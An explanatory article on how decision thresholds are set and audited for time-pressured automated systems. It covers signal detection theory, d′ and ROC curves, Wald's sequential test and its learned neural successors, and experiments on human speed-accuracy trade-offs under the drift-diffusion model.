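# Decision thresholds for AI systems that must act under time pressure: how they are set and audited

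## Two kinds of error, and the price of waiting

A decision threshold is the amount of evidence at which an automated system acts. Every machine that turns an uncertain measurement into a yes or a no has one, even if nobody wrote it down. Examples include implanted defibrillators, automatic brakes in cars, earthquake alert networks, and hospital software that flags patients who may be getting worse. These systems also work against a deadline. Measuring for longer would usually make the decision more reliable, but it may then come too late to help.

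The alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground is a fairly simple case. Its sensors are imperfect, and it has to sound while the aircraft still has room to climb. A warning when the aircraft is in no danger is a *false alarm*, and a needed warning that never comes, or comes too late to matter, is a *miss*. *Delay* is the time from the first available evidence to the moment the action takes effect, which here includes the seconds the pilot takes to respond. Raising the threshold for sounding the alarm reduces false alarms but adds delay and misses.

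Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, thought that the cockpit alarms of their day went off far too often, and blamed middling sensors and lenient thresholds. Pilots were reluctant to act on warnings that were probably false, since acting can be very disruptive, and some people feared that crews would ignore a real emergency or respond to it slowly. False alarms can therefore delay the response to a later, real emergency. They added that nobody had yet forced manufacturers to consider the false-alarm rate when choosing a threshold.

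### Overlapping evidence

The standard account of such choices is signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the Second World War, when engineers needed to know how well their equipment distinguished enemy planes from random interference. The theory took shape in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked there on the mathematics of ideal detectors, and their colleagues applied the ideas to human hearing and sight. The theory spread to medicine in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) lists the theory's main graph among the standard tools for assessing machine-learning classifiers.

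The theory begins by reducing all the evidence to one number, which tends to be higher when the event is real. Swets and colleagues use the pressure of fluid in the eye as a sign of glaucoma. In their made-up figures, a pressure below 10 always means a healthy eye and a pressure above 40 always means a diseased one, but both kinds of eye produce readings in between. On a graph of how often each reading occurs, the two groups form overlapping humps, and any threshold in the overlap misclassifies some eyes from each group. A threshold of 20 catches 90% of the diseased eyes but wrongly flags half of the healthy ones, while a threshold of 35 flags very few healthy eyes but misses more than half of the diseased ones.

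Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The *hit rate* is the share of real events on which the system acts, and the miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-events on which the system acts. Medical studies call the hit rate "sensitivity", but that word means something else in signal detection theory.

How well the evidence separates the two groups, whatever the threshold, is the system's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". In the simplest version of the theory both humps are bell curves of the same width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

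d′ = (average evidence with the event − average evidence without it) / standard deviation

A d′ of 0 means the evidence is worthless. A d′ of 2 is already respectable, since a threshold midway between the humps then produces a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Scurich, John and Burns collected published values in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* and found about 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts and 2.0 for the blood test for prostate cancer. Most tests in common use fall between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare.

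An outsider can work out d′ from the two rates alone, as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Wixted uses a memory test to show why d′ is worth calculating. One person recognises 84% of the faces seen before and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Another scores 98% and 50%. Averaged over both kinds of face, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so the second seems to have the worse memory. Yet d′ is about 2 for both, and the second person is just saying yes on weaker evidence. Anyone who audits a machine by its percentage of correct decisions can likewise mistake a different threshold for a worse ability to tell the cases apart.

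The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system never acts, to the top right, where it always does. As d′ increases, the curve bows further towards the top left, and the area beneath it rises from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so reaching a higher curve requires better evidence.

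The curve doesn't determine which point is best. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), a longer paper by the same authors, illustrates this with breast screening. Suppose radiologists act when the probability of cancer reaches 5%, and that this finds 80 of every 100 cancers but raises a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 of every 100 cancers but raises a false alarm for 50 of every 100 healthy women. Both pairs of figures give a d′ of about 1.7, so the evidence is equally good at either threshold. Whether finding the 15 extra cancers justifies the 30 extra false alarms depends on the harm or benefit of each outcome and on how many of the women have cancer.

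### Where the threshold should go

The consequences of each error and the rarity of what is being detected often favor different thresholds. Missing a crack in an aircraft wing can kill everyone on board, which argues for a lenient threshold that flags a wing on weak evidence. But cracks are so rare that such a threshold would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners and radiologists, and derives the rule that resolves it.

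The system should act when the expected loss from acting is smaller than the expected loss from holding back, that is, when

P(no event, given the evidence) × cost of a false alarm < P(event, given the evidence) × cost of a miss.

Bayes' rule splits the odds on the left and right of that inequality into what was known beforehand and what the evidence adds. What the evidence adds is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the reading is if the event is real than if it is not. On the graph of the two humps it is the height of one divided by the height of the other, and on the ROC curve it is the slope. Rearranging gives the rule, which is to act when the likelihood ratio exceeds

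(probability of no event / probability of event) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The loss from either kind of error is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been with the correct decision in the same situation. A miss therefore causes little loss if catching the event would have changed little, however terrible the event. For two bell curves of equal width, the threshold is then d′/2 + ln(ratio)/d′ standard deviations above the centre of the no-event curve.

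If an event occurs in 1 case in 1,000, a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and d′ is 2, the best likelihood ratio for the threshold is 999 × 1/100, or about 10. This puts the threshold 2.15 standard deviations above the no-event mean, where the hit rate is about 44% and the false-alarm rate about 1.6%. In a million cases, the system catches about 440 of the 1,000 events and raises some 15,700 false alarms, so about 3% of its alarms are correct.

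That system is the best available when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, even though it looks broken. Its threshold is a probability of about 1%, the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Even an alarm with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, mainly because collisions have a low *base rate*, meaning they occur in few of the cases the system sees.

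The table compares this threshold with two alternatives and with the same system given better evidence. The last column totals the errors, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100.

| Per million cases, 1,000 of them real events | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 100,000 |
| d′ = 2, threshold midway (ratio 1) | 841 | 159 | 158,500 | 0.5% | 174,400 |
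| d′ = 2, best threshold (ratio 10) | 440 | 560 | 15,700 | 2.7% | 71,700 |
| d′ = 2.83, best threshold (ratio 10) | 726 | 274 | 12,900 | 5.3% | 40,300 |

The midway threshold catches nearly twice as many events as the best one, but still does worse than switching the system off. It is also a popular default. In their introductory example, Scurich and colleagues pick the cut-off with the largest sum of hit rate and correct-rejection rate, which is the midway point when the bell curves are equal. That choice is right only when the base rate and the relative harm of the two errors cancel out, and the formula they give later in the same report allows for both. Landy reports that when the odds or the payoffs are lopsided, people usually shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

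The percentages assume equal bell curves, and they are most sensitive to that assumption far out in the tail, where thresholds for rare events fall. The rule itself holds without the assumption, because a likelihood ratio has the same meaning for curves of any shape. If one curve is wider than the other, though, the best policy may be to act on very low readings as well as very high ones.

### What a longer look buys

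The last row of the table shows the result when the system watches for twice as long. After m looks, the signal has grown m times but the noise only √m times, because the noise partly cancels, so d′ grows with the square root of the observation time. Doubling the time raises d′ from 2 to 2.83. Hits rise from 44% to about 73% and false alarms fall from 1.6% to about 1.3%, whereas changing the threshold alone could not have improved both rates at once. The total cost drops by more than two fifths.

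A detector's sensitivity, d′, can grow with the square root of the number of looks when the noise in each look is independent and the detector combines the looks properly. A smudge on a camera lens breaks the first condition because it persists from one frame to the next. The second is also easy to get wrong, as *Deferred decision in human signal detection* (Swets and Birdsall, 1967) found with six high-school students who listened for a faint tone in noise. Three had practised by rating how likely a tone was, and three by answering yes or no. Over six successive listening intervals, the average d′ of the raters rose from 1.07 to 2.92, slightly better than the square root predicts. The yes-or-no group rose from 1.19 to 2.34, below the predicted 2.91. Swets and Birdsall suspected that this group was adding up its yes-or-no answers and ignoring how strong each piece of evidence was. Three listeners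 per group is a very small sample, but the difference appeared again when they repeated the experiment. A machine loses the same information if it reduces every sensor reading to a yes or no before combining them.

Waiting looks like a pure gain on these figures because the calculation includes no penalty for it. This omission goes back to the founding problem. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) imagined an observer who receives a varying voltage during "a prescribed observation interval", set by someone else, and must then decide whether the voltage contains a signal. When the interval is fixed, the quality of the decision is the "sole concern", as Swets and Birdsall put it, and the observer should use all the time allowed.

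Under time pressure, a longer look can make some hits arrive too late to help. In the worked example, each of the 726 hits that comes too late becomes a miss, with a penalty of 100. If the threshold stays the same, waiting has no net benefit once about 43% of the hits come too late. An alarm that has two seconds to act may reach that point immediately, while one that has a minute may never reach it. The theory includes a penalty for observing only when the observer may choose how long to look. Abraham Wald's sequential test does this by stopping once the accumulated evidence crosses a boundary, and the drift-diffusion model describes human choices in much the same way.

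### Three questions for every case

The designers may have calculated the threshold from a base rate and a stated judgment of how bad each kind of error is. Scurich and colleagues note that designers can avoid stating that judgment by fixing one error rate at a tolerable level and accepting whatever the other turns out to be. With a d′ of 1, a limit of 1% on false alarms means missing about 90% of events. An auditor can still calculate the relative weight such a limit implies. In the example above, a designer who capped false alarms at 1% would be treating one miss as about as bad as 70 false alarms. Delay also needs a figure, either a penalty per second or a deadline.

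Someone has to choose the acceptable trade-off, which Scurich and colleagues call "an inherently subjective value judgment". Who should choose it is a separate question. Sometimes whoever wrote the software does. Swets and colleagues complain of programs that return only a yes or no, using an often unexplained threshold that may be the one that gives the most correct decisions. In the worked example, that threshold would be right 99.9% of the time and would catch 7 of every 1,000 events. In other cases the threshold was set for a different purpose. Laboratories first set the thresholds of HIV antibody tests to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and then kept them for telling people whether they were infected.

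*Threshold drift* is a change over time in the errors or delay that a threshold produces, and it can happen without anyone changing the setting. If the event in the example became ten times rarer, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would stay the same, but the share of alarms that were true would fall from about 3% to 0.3%, and the best likelihood ratio would rise from 10 to 100. If the sensors deteriorated, d′ would fall. Distinguishing that from a changed setting requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and to estimate the hit rate, someone has to go back and find the events that never triggered an alarm.

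## Wald's sequential test and wartime inspection

In the calculations so far, the observer had a fixed time to look. A *sequential test* instead adds up evidence as it arrives and stops when the total crosses a *boundary*, so clear cases take less time than doubtful ones. In 1943, Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, worked out where to put the boundaries after a navy captain complained that weapons trials took too long.

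### The captain's complaint

Wald worked with the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* traces the group to the summer of 1942, when Warren Weaver, who was organising mathematical work for the armed forces, wanted people who could make a difficult theory of air combat usable. The statistician Harold Hotelling referred Weaver to two former students, W. Allen Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz. The main account of what came next is Wallis's 1980 memoir, which *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes at length.

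Testing new ordnance meant firing thousands of rounds. Captain Garret Schuyler of the navy's Bureau of Ordnance told Wallis that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that a new weapon was much better or much worse than hoped. Schuyler wanted a rule, written in advance, that would end a trial as early as such an officer would. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), he was trying to estimate how often anti-aircraft fire would hit a dive bomber heading straight for the gun.

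In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig had proposed a partial solution for factory inspection. Inspectors would judge a batch on a small sample if it was clearly good or clearly bad, and take a second sample only in borderline cases. Wallis and his colleague, the economist Milton Friedman, wanted to extend this idea. They had noticed that the result of even a fixed-length test is often settled before the test ends. If 11 defects in 100 items condemn a batch, an inspector can stop after finding the eleventh. A test designed from the start for early stopping might be more efficient still, even if it would be a worse test for anyone who examined all 100 items.

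The two made some progress, then decided to hand the problem to a stronger mathematician, Wald, knowing that they might get little credit for it. Wald was unenthusiastic when they met. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical, but that he expected sequential tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he called again to say that sequential tests did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them.

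The National Defense Research Committee thought the method useful enough to keep secret from the enemy for a while. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* in June 1945 and a book, *Sequential Analysis*, in 1947. Others had developed the same test independently. In *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, Moehlis, Brown and colleagues credit George Barnard in Britain and add that Alan Turing and his co-workers used the test at Bletchley Park against the German navy's Enigma code.

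### How the test works

The designer first specifies the probability of every possible reading under each of two possible states of the world, here "event" and "no event". The designer also chooses two error rates, the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), an article for a wider audience, Wald left it to the investigator to decide what risks of error were acceptable.

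The system then keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each reading it adds the natural logarithm of that reading's likelihood ratio. (Independent likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add.) It then follows one of these rules:

- if the total is at or above ln A, act;
- if the total is at or below ln B, dismiss the case;
- otherwise, take another reading.

The boundaries follow from the error rates in a few lines. Consider every sequence of readings that ends at the upper boundary. Each of them is at least A times as probable with the event as without it, so the same must hold for all of them together. With the event, their total probability is the hit rate, 1 − β. Without it, their total probability is the false-alarm rate, α. Therefore

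1 − β ≥ A × α, which gives A ≤ (1 − β)/α.

The sequences that end at the lower boundary are at most B times as probable with the event as without it. Their total probabilities are β and 1 − α, so

β ≤ B × (1 − α), which gives B ≥ β/(1 − α).

The two sides would be equal if the total always landed exactly on a boundary. The last reading usually carries it a little past, but Wald found that designers lose little by treating the two sides as equal and setting A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). The boundaries then depend only on the two error rates, so the designer can set them without working out how long the test will last.

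Suppose the readings follow a bell curve whose average is half a standard deviation higher when the event is real, so d′ is 0.5 and a single reading is poor evidence. If the designer accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, A is 95 and B is about 0.05, and the boundaries on the running total are 4.55 and −2.99. A reading that lies y standard deviations above the no-event average adds 0.5 × (y − 0.25). A reading of 1.25 adds 0.5, a reading of −0.35 subtracts 0.3, and a reading of 0.25, midway between the two averages, leaves the total unchanged.

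The total rises by an average of 0.125 per reading if the event is real and falls by the same amount if it isn't. Dividing the average final total by the average step gives the expected number of readings:

with the event: (0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99) / 0.125 ≈ 33

without it: (0.99 × 2.99 − 0.01 × 4.55) / 0.125 ≈ 23

A test of fixed length would need a d′ of 3.97 to meet the same two limits. Since d′ grows with the square root of the number of readings, the test would need (3.97/0.5)², or just over 63, which rounds up to 64 readings in every case. The sequential test needs about half as many on average when the event is real and almost two thirds fewer when it isn't. Allowing for the overshoot at the boundaries raises the average number of readings to about 36 and 26, but lowers the error rates to about 0.8% and 3.7%.

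Repeating an ordinary 1% test after each reading could give the same speed, but each repetition gives noise another chance to cross the threshold, and with enough repetitions a false alarm is certain. Wojton and colleagues list uncorrected repeated looks among the most common problems with sequential methods. A boundary on the likelihood ratio limits this risk. If there is no event, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 95 is at most 1 in 95, however long the system keeps taking readings.

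The base rate still matters. With 1 real event in 1,000 cases, only about 9% of alarms at the upper boundary are true. Moehlis and colleagues give a version of the test that accounts for the base rate by multiplying both boundaries by the odds against the event. The boundaries then limit the probability of being wrong at the moment of decision. With an event this rare and the limits used here, the new lower boundary lies above the starting point, so the system would dismiss every case without taking a reading. That is logical, since only 1 in 1,000 dismissals would be wrong, but the system would miss every real event.

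### The fastest test on average

Wald suspected early on that no other test could be quicker for the same error rates, and Wald and Wolfowitz proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). No test with equal or lower false-alarm and miss rates, whether fixed-length or sequential, needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test, either when the event is real or when it isn't. Wald's test therefore minimises both averages, with no trade-off between them.

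The proof goes through a second way of specifying the problem, in which the designer states costs and leaves the error rates to follow from them. Each observation costs c, and each kind of error has its own cost. The average cost per case is then

P(no event) × (α × cost of a false alarm + c × average readings without the event) + P(event) × (β × cost of a miss + c × average readings with the event).

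For any base rate and any pair of boundaries on either side of the starting point, some choice of losses for errors and observations makes those boundaries the policy with the lowest expected loss. Another test with equal or lower error rates can't have a lower expected loss, so it can't use fewer observations on average across the two states, weighted by the base rate. Because this is true at every base rate, including those close to 0 and 1, the other test can't use fewer on average in either state.

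This version adds a loss for delay, so an auditor can compare the implied loss from each error with the loss from taking another reading. In the worked example, let each reading add one unit of loss, and treat the test's running total as changing smoothly. If half of all cases are real events, the boundaries are optimal when the loss is about 820 units for a false alarm and 220 for a miss. If 1 case in 1,000 is real, the same boundaries are optimal when the loss is about 60 units for a false alarm and 158,000 for a miss. When events are this rare, the error limits imply that a miss is about 2,600 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the limit is stricter for false alarms (1%) than for misses (5%).

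### When the assumptions fail

Wald's guarantee holds only if the designer knows how the readings behave in each state. If the noise in the example is 20% larger than the designer believed, the false-alarm rate nearly quadruples. The readings must also be independent, because otherwise the test counts some information twice. A correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring readings has about the same effect as the extra noise. Sensors that sample many times a second can easily produce much higher correlations, which would make the system reach its boundaries quickly and with too much confidence.

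The real state must also be one of the two the designer described, but an actual event may be half or twice as strong as the one specified. The table applies Wald's approximations, which ignore overshoot, to the worked example and compares the result with the fixed test of 64 readings.

| True average, in standard deviations | Sequential test: average readings | Sequential test: chance of acting | Fixed test: readings | Fixed test: chance of acting |
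|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no event, as specified) | 23 | 1% | 64 | 1% |
| 0.25 (halfway) | 54 | 40% | 64 | 37% |
| 0.5 (event, as specified) | 33 | 95% | 64 | 95% |
| 1 (twice as strong) | 12 | almost 100% | 64 | almost 100% |

The strong event is the case Schuyler had in mind, and the sequential test detects it in 12 readings. With the halfway event, the running total has no tendency to rise or fall, so it fluctuates until it crosses a boundary by chance. Both tests are about equally likely to reach either decision, but the sequential test can take a very long time to reach one. With overshoot included, it averages about 63 readings, which eliminates the saving, and about one run in nine is still undecided after 128.

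Wald knew that his first limits on the expected number of observations were of little use in this region, and he derived better ones in *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations* (1946). Later statisticians looked for tests that minimise the largest expected number of observations, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* lists as the Kiefer–Weiss problem. For a designer, the size of the hypothesised event therefore matters as much as the error rates. Somebody has to decide what the smallest event worth acting on is, and the hypothesised event should be that size.

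The most serious limitation of Wald's test for a system under time pressure is that it has no deadline. The 1948 theorem concerns the average number of readings, but a deadline cuts off the slowest cases. In the example, about 10% of real events are still undecided after 64 readings, when the fixed test would give its answer. A system that must decide by then has to guess in those cases. *CC-AOS* (2026), a paper on training networks to stop at the right moment, explains that a deadline makes the value of another observation depend on the time remaining, and that the best boundaries generally move closer together as that time runs out.

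Military testers deal with the problem by setting a maximum test length. The US handbook on reliability testing tells them to plan for that maximum, since a schedule based on the expected length would often overrun. Even so, Wojton and colleagues found in 2020 that the American defence department, for which Wald's method was invented, rarely used it. One obstacle is that officials fix the number of test runs and their resources early on. Another is that scoring one run can take longer than the gap before the next. An automatic system faces the second obstacle too if it takes longer to process a reading than to collect one.

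Finally, the event must be either present or absent throughout the test. A patient who is well at noon and deteriorates at three o'clock doesn't meet this condition, and years of normal readings would have pushed the total far below zero. To detect such changes, engineers use the CUSUM chart, a relative of Wald's test that resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below.

### Boundaries on learned evidence

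Wald's method needs the probability of each reading in each state, which nobody can write down for a video or a brain recording. A neural network can instead learn from labelled examples to estimate the likelihood ratio directly, and the system can then add up the estimates and apply the boundaries. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) introduced an early version called SPRT-TANDEM, where SPRT stands for "sequential probability ratio test", the usual name of Wald's method. According to a follow-up, *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023), the rule remains optimal for two classes with independent observations. With dependent observations or more than two classes, it is only asymptotically optimal, meaning that it approaches the best possible performance as the permitted error rates shrink towards zero. A system with time for only a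 few observations may be far from that limit.

*Learning the Optimal Stopping for Early Classification within Finite Horizons* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2025) added the deadline. In one example, a face-recognition checkpoint must detect someone wearing a mask or holding up a photograph before that person has walked through. The paper's system, FIRMBOUND, uses Wald's second specification, with a penalty for each kind of error and for each observation. In principle, the best rule is found by working backwards from the deadline, when the system must decide. One step earlier, it should continue only if the expected penalty for continuing, including the penalty for the extra observation, is lower than the expected penalty for deciding now. The same comparison is repeated for each earlier step, back to the start. This takes too much computing for real data, so FIRMBOUND uses training examples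 to learn the expected penalty for continuing.

Researchers at the Japanese company NEC tested it on artificial data, videos of faces and human movement, and a standard set of sensor recordings. It often made fewer errors than Wald's test with constant boundaries. Its decision times also varied less, even where it was no more accurate, and this helps a system with a deadline.

FIRMBOUND requires somebody to state how many observations an error is worth. The method in *Primal–Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) instead lets the designer set a target hit rate and a limit on observation. In simulations it came close to the best possible stopping rule. Hospitals and regulators may well find such targets easier to agree on than the relative weight of errors and observations, but the targets still imply such a weight, as Wald's α and β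 do.

All these methods depend on accurate learned likelihood ratios, which *CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) checked unusually thoroughly. The system uses electrical recordings from the scalp to identify which of two people a listener is attending to, which might one day let a hearing aid amplify the right voice. Each second of recording yields a score, and the system adds up the scores until the total reaches a boundary on either side of zero. The raw scores were overconfident, so Alavi and Williamson multiplied them by a single number fitted on separate data. They then compared the predicted accuracy at each boundary with the accuracy they obtained on six sets of recordings.

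| Boundary on the running total | Accuracy promised | Accuracy obtained, lowest to highest of six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 74.9–80.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 86.1–90.6% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 96.1–98.0% |

The agreement was good for such noisy data. Decisions at the low boundary were slightly more accurate than predicted, because a single second of evidence could push the total well past the boundary. At the high boundary they were slightly less accurate, because the small correlation between neighbouring seconds had time to build up. The speed was also close to Wald's prediction. With the boundary at 2, the sequential rule was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate than a fixed-length rule that took the same time on average.

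The accuracies in the table exclude decisions that were forced because the recording ended before the total reached a boundary. With the boundary at 2, these forced decisions made up 3% to 38% of all decisions, depending on the dataset, and only 63% to 80% of them were correct. In the dataset with the most forced decisions, overall accuracy was 78%, ten points below the level the boundary was meant to guarantee. Alavi and Williamson point out that continuous listening has no such cut-off. Because a braking system does have one, anyone auditing it should ask whether its published accuracy includes the cases in which time ran out.

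The slowest decisions, those that took 17 seconds or more, were also up to 9.7 percentage points less accurate than the boundary implied. Many came from stretches where the recording followed the speech poorly, and there the single correction factor, which was right on average, overstated the evidence. The same error could affect all of a system's decisions if its sensors deteriorated after the correction was fitted. If the scores became twice as large as the evidence justified, a boundary of 2 would work like a boundary of 1, and accuracy at the boundary would fall from 88% to 73% even though no setting had changed.

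## What experiments show about how people trade speed for accuracy

Psychologists have long used Wald's test to model how people make quick choices. According to Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, the statistician Mervyn Stone proposed in 1960 that a person choosing between two answers adds up likelihood ratios until the total reaches a boundary. In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff replaced Stone's separate samples with a continuous stream of evidence, which produced what psychologists call the *drift-diffusion model*. Experimenters cannot observe a person's boundary directly, so they infer it from errors and response times, as an outside auditor often must with a machine.

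### The drift-diffusion model

The model follows a running total, x, which starts at zero. In each short interval dt it changes by

dx = A dt + c dW.

A is the *drift rate*, the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. (It has nothing to do with threshold drift.) The other term is noise of size c, which averages zero and can push the total either way. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches +z first and the wrong one if it reaches −z first. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two standard formulas:

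error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. A measured response time also includes T₀, the time needed to see the stimulus and press a key.

Both formulas follow from Wald's reasoning. When the total reaches a boundary, the chosen answer is exp(2Az/c²) times as likely to be right as wrong, which gives the error rate. The mean decision time is again the average final total, here z × (1 − 2 × error rate), divided by the average speed, A. A continuous total can't overshoot the boundary, so Wald's approximations become exact.

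If A, c and z all equal 1 and time is in seconds, the error rate is 11.9% and the mean decision time is 0.76 seconds. Doubling the boundary z cuts the error rate to 1.8% but raises the mean time to 1.93 seconds, and about 7% of decisions then take more than 4 seconds.

Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this account. The monkeys watched moving dots and reported their direction by looking towards one of two targets. Bogacz and colleagues describe how neurons in a region that guides eye movements fired faster and faster as the animal watched, and how the moment their firing reached a fixed level predicted the response.

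### The boundary that earns the most

Neither formula determines how high the boundary should be. In 2002 Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen suggested that people choose the one with the highest *reward rate*, the average number of rewards per unit of time. For someone who makes one choice after another and earns a reward for each correct answer,

reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (mean decision time + T₀ + D + error rate × Dₚ),

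where D is the gap before the next trial and Dₚ is any extra wait after an error. A very low boundary wastes trials on errors, and a very high one leaves time for few trials. A single boundary gives the highest rate, and it satisfies

exp(2Az/c²) − 1 = 2(A/c)² × (D + Dₚ + T₀ − z/A).

The table continues the example, with A and c equal to 1, no extra wait after errors, and a combined 2 seconds for T₀ and the gap.

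| Boundary z | Error rate | Mean decision time | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 0 s | 15.0 |
| 0.30 | 35% | 0.09 s | 18.6 |
| 0.65 (best) | 21% | 0.37 s | 19.9 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 s | 19.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 s | 15.0 |

Someone who is right 98% of the time earns no more in this task than someone who guesses. The best boundary gives an error in about one trial in five, because the next chance to earn comes two seconds later. If the wait were four seconds, the best boundary would rise to 0.98 and the error rate would fall to 12%.

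The rate also falls more steeply below the best boundary than above it. Setting the boundary 0.35 too low reduces earnings by about 7%, while setting it 0.35 too high reduces them by about 4%. Someone unsure of the best setting would therefore lose less by erring on the high side, at least in a task like this one with no deadline.

### Do people find it?

*Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* (Bogacz, Hu and colleagues, 2010) reports the most direct test, a pair of experiments at Princeton. In one, 20 adults watched a cloud of dots, 11% of which moved together, and reported whether those dots moved left or right. In the other, 60 adults judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a 100-cell grid. Each correct answer earned 1 cent, and the top earner in each group of 20 won $100. Blocks of trials lasted a fixed 7 or 4 minutes, so slow choices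 cost money. The gap between trials was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. In one other condition, it was 0.5 seconds, plus a further 1.5 seconds after an error.

As the theory predicts, participants set higher boundaries when the gap was longer, but on average they waited too long. In the grid experiment, their boundaries were significantly above the best value in seven of the eight combinations of gap and difficulty. Under the formula, a 2-second gap should produce the same boundary as a 0.5-second gap with a 1.5-second penalty, since only the sum matters, but participants as a whole treated the two differently.

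The top-earning half of the grid group came much closer. Their boundaries were indistinguishable from the best value in seven of the eight conditions, and they treated the two kinds of delay alike. This comparison is partly circular, since people who set the most profitable boundary will tend to earn the most, but it does show that people can reach the optimum in a single session. The high earners also adjusted quickly, and the difference in their response times between short and long gaps settled within about 20 trials.

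In an earlier study, Simen and colleagues (2009) collected far more data from each of only nine people. According to Bogacz and colleagues, these participants also raised their boundaries for longer gaps and set them too high on average.

One explanation for the extra waiting is that people dislike being wrong. The middle 60% of earners in the Princeton experiments behaved roughly as if each error cost them half of what a correct answer earned, although there was no fine for errors. Another explanation is that people can't judge short intervals precisely, so they don't know how much time a slow choice wastes. Waiting slightly too long loses less reward than choosing slightly too soon, so a person who is unsure of the timing does well to wait a little longer.

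Balci and colleagues tested both explanations by giving people much more practice. Seventeen adults judged moving dots in 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions, earning 2 cents per correct answer. The share of dots that moved together was 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32%, and stayed the same throughout each five-minute block. After about five sessions, their decision times were close to the best possible for the three highest shares. From the tenth session on, they earned about 98% of the maximum reward rate at those shares.

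That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the curve is flat near its top. In the example above, a boundary 50% higher than the best one still earns 96% of the maximum. Balci and colleagues therefore also counted only the earnings above what guessing would earn. By that stricter measure, the boundary in the example would score 85%, but their participants still scored above 95%.

Participants favored accuracy less with practice, and much of their remaining excess waiting was related to poor timing. People whose attempts to reproduce a one-second interval varied more also departed further from the best decision times. Even with practice, participants kept looking when none of the dots moved together, although the best policy was to guess immediately, and they earned only 78% of the maximum in those blocks. Nobody had told them that some blocks contained no signal.

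Some waiting that looks wasteful may also be useful later. Melnikoff, Barrett and Cohen propose that people deliberate for longer than is optimal under standard theories because they value information as well as money. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* found that when rats responded at a speed that reduced their immediate reward, they could learn faster and earn more reward in total. A reward rate measured over one session leaves out that benefit.

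### When the boundary should fall

A constant boundary is best when trials are equally difficult and have no deadline, but it is no longer best when there is one. Suppose that A and c are 1 and that any decision taking longer than 3 seconds counts as a failure. With a boundary of 2, only 1.8% of completed decisions are wrong, but about 16% of trials run out of time, so about 18% of trials fail overall. With a boundary of 1, fewer than 1% of trials run out of time and about 13% fail overall. The lower boundary therefore produces fewer failures, even though its error rate on completed decisions is more than six times as high.

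As with Wald's test, a boundary that falls as time runs out can improve on both, because near the deadline the only alternative to acting on weak evidence is certain failure. Peter Frazier and Angela Yu showed in 2008 that the same holds when the decision-maker doesn't know exactly when the deadline will come. For many patterns of uncertainty, the best boundary falls steadily.

Uncertainty about the quality of the evidence has a similar effect, even with no deadline. Suppose the boundary is 1, half of all trials have a drift rate of 1, and the other half have a drift rate of 0, which makes their evidence pure noise. Among trials still undecided after 2 seconds, about 71% are pure noise, and after 4 seconds about 87% are. The longer a decision takes, the less likely further waiting is to help, so the decision-maker should decide on less evidence as time passes. Drugowitsch and colleagues analysed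 decisions of this kind in 2012 and found that the best boundary falls with time.

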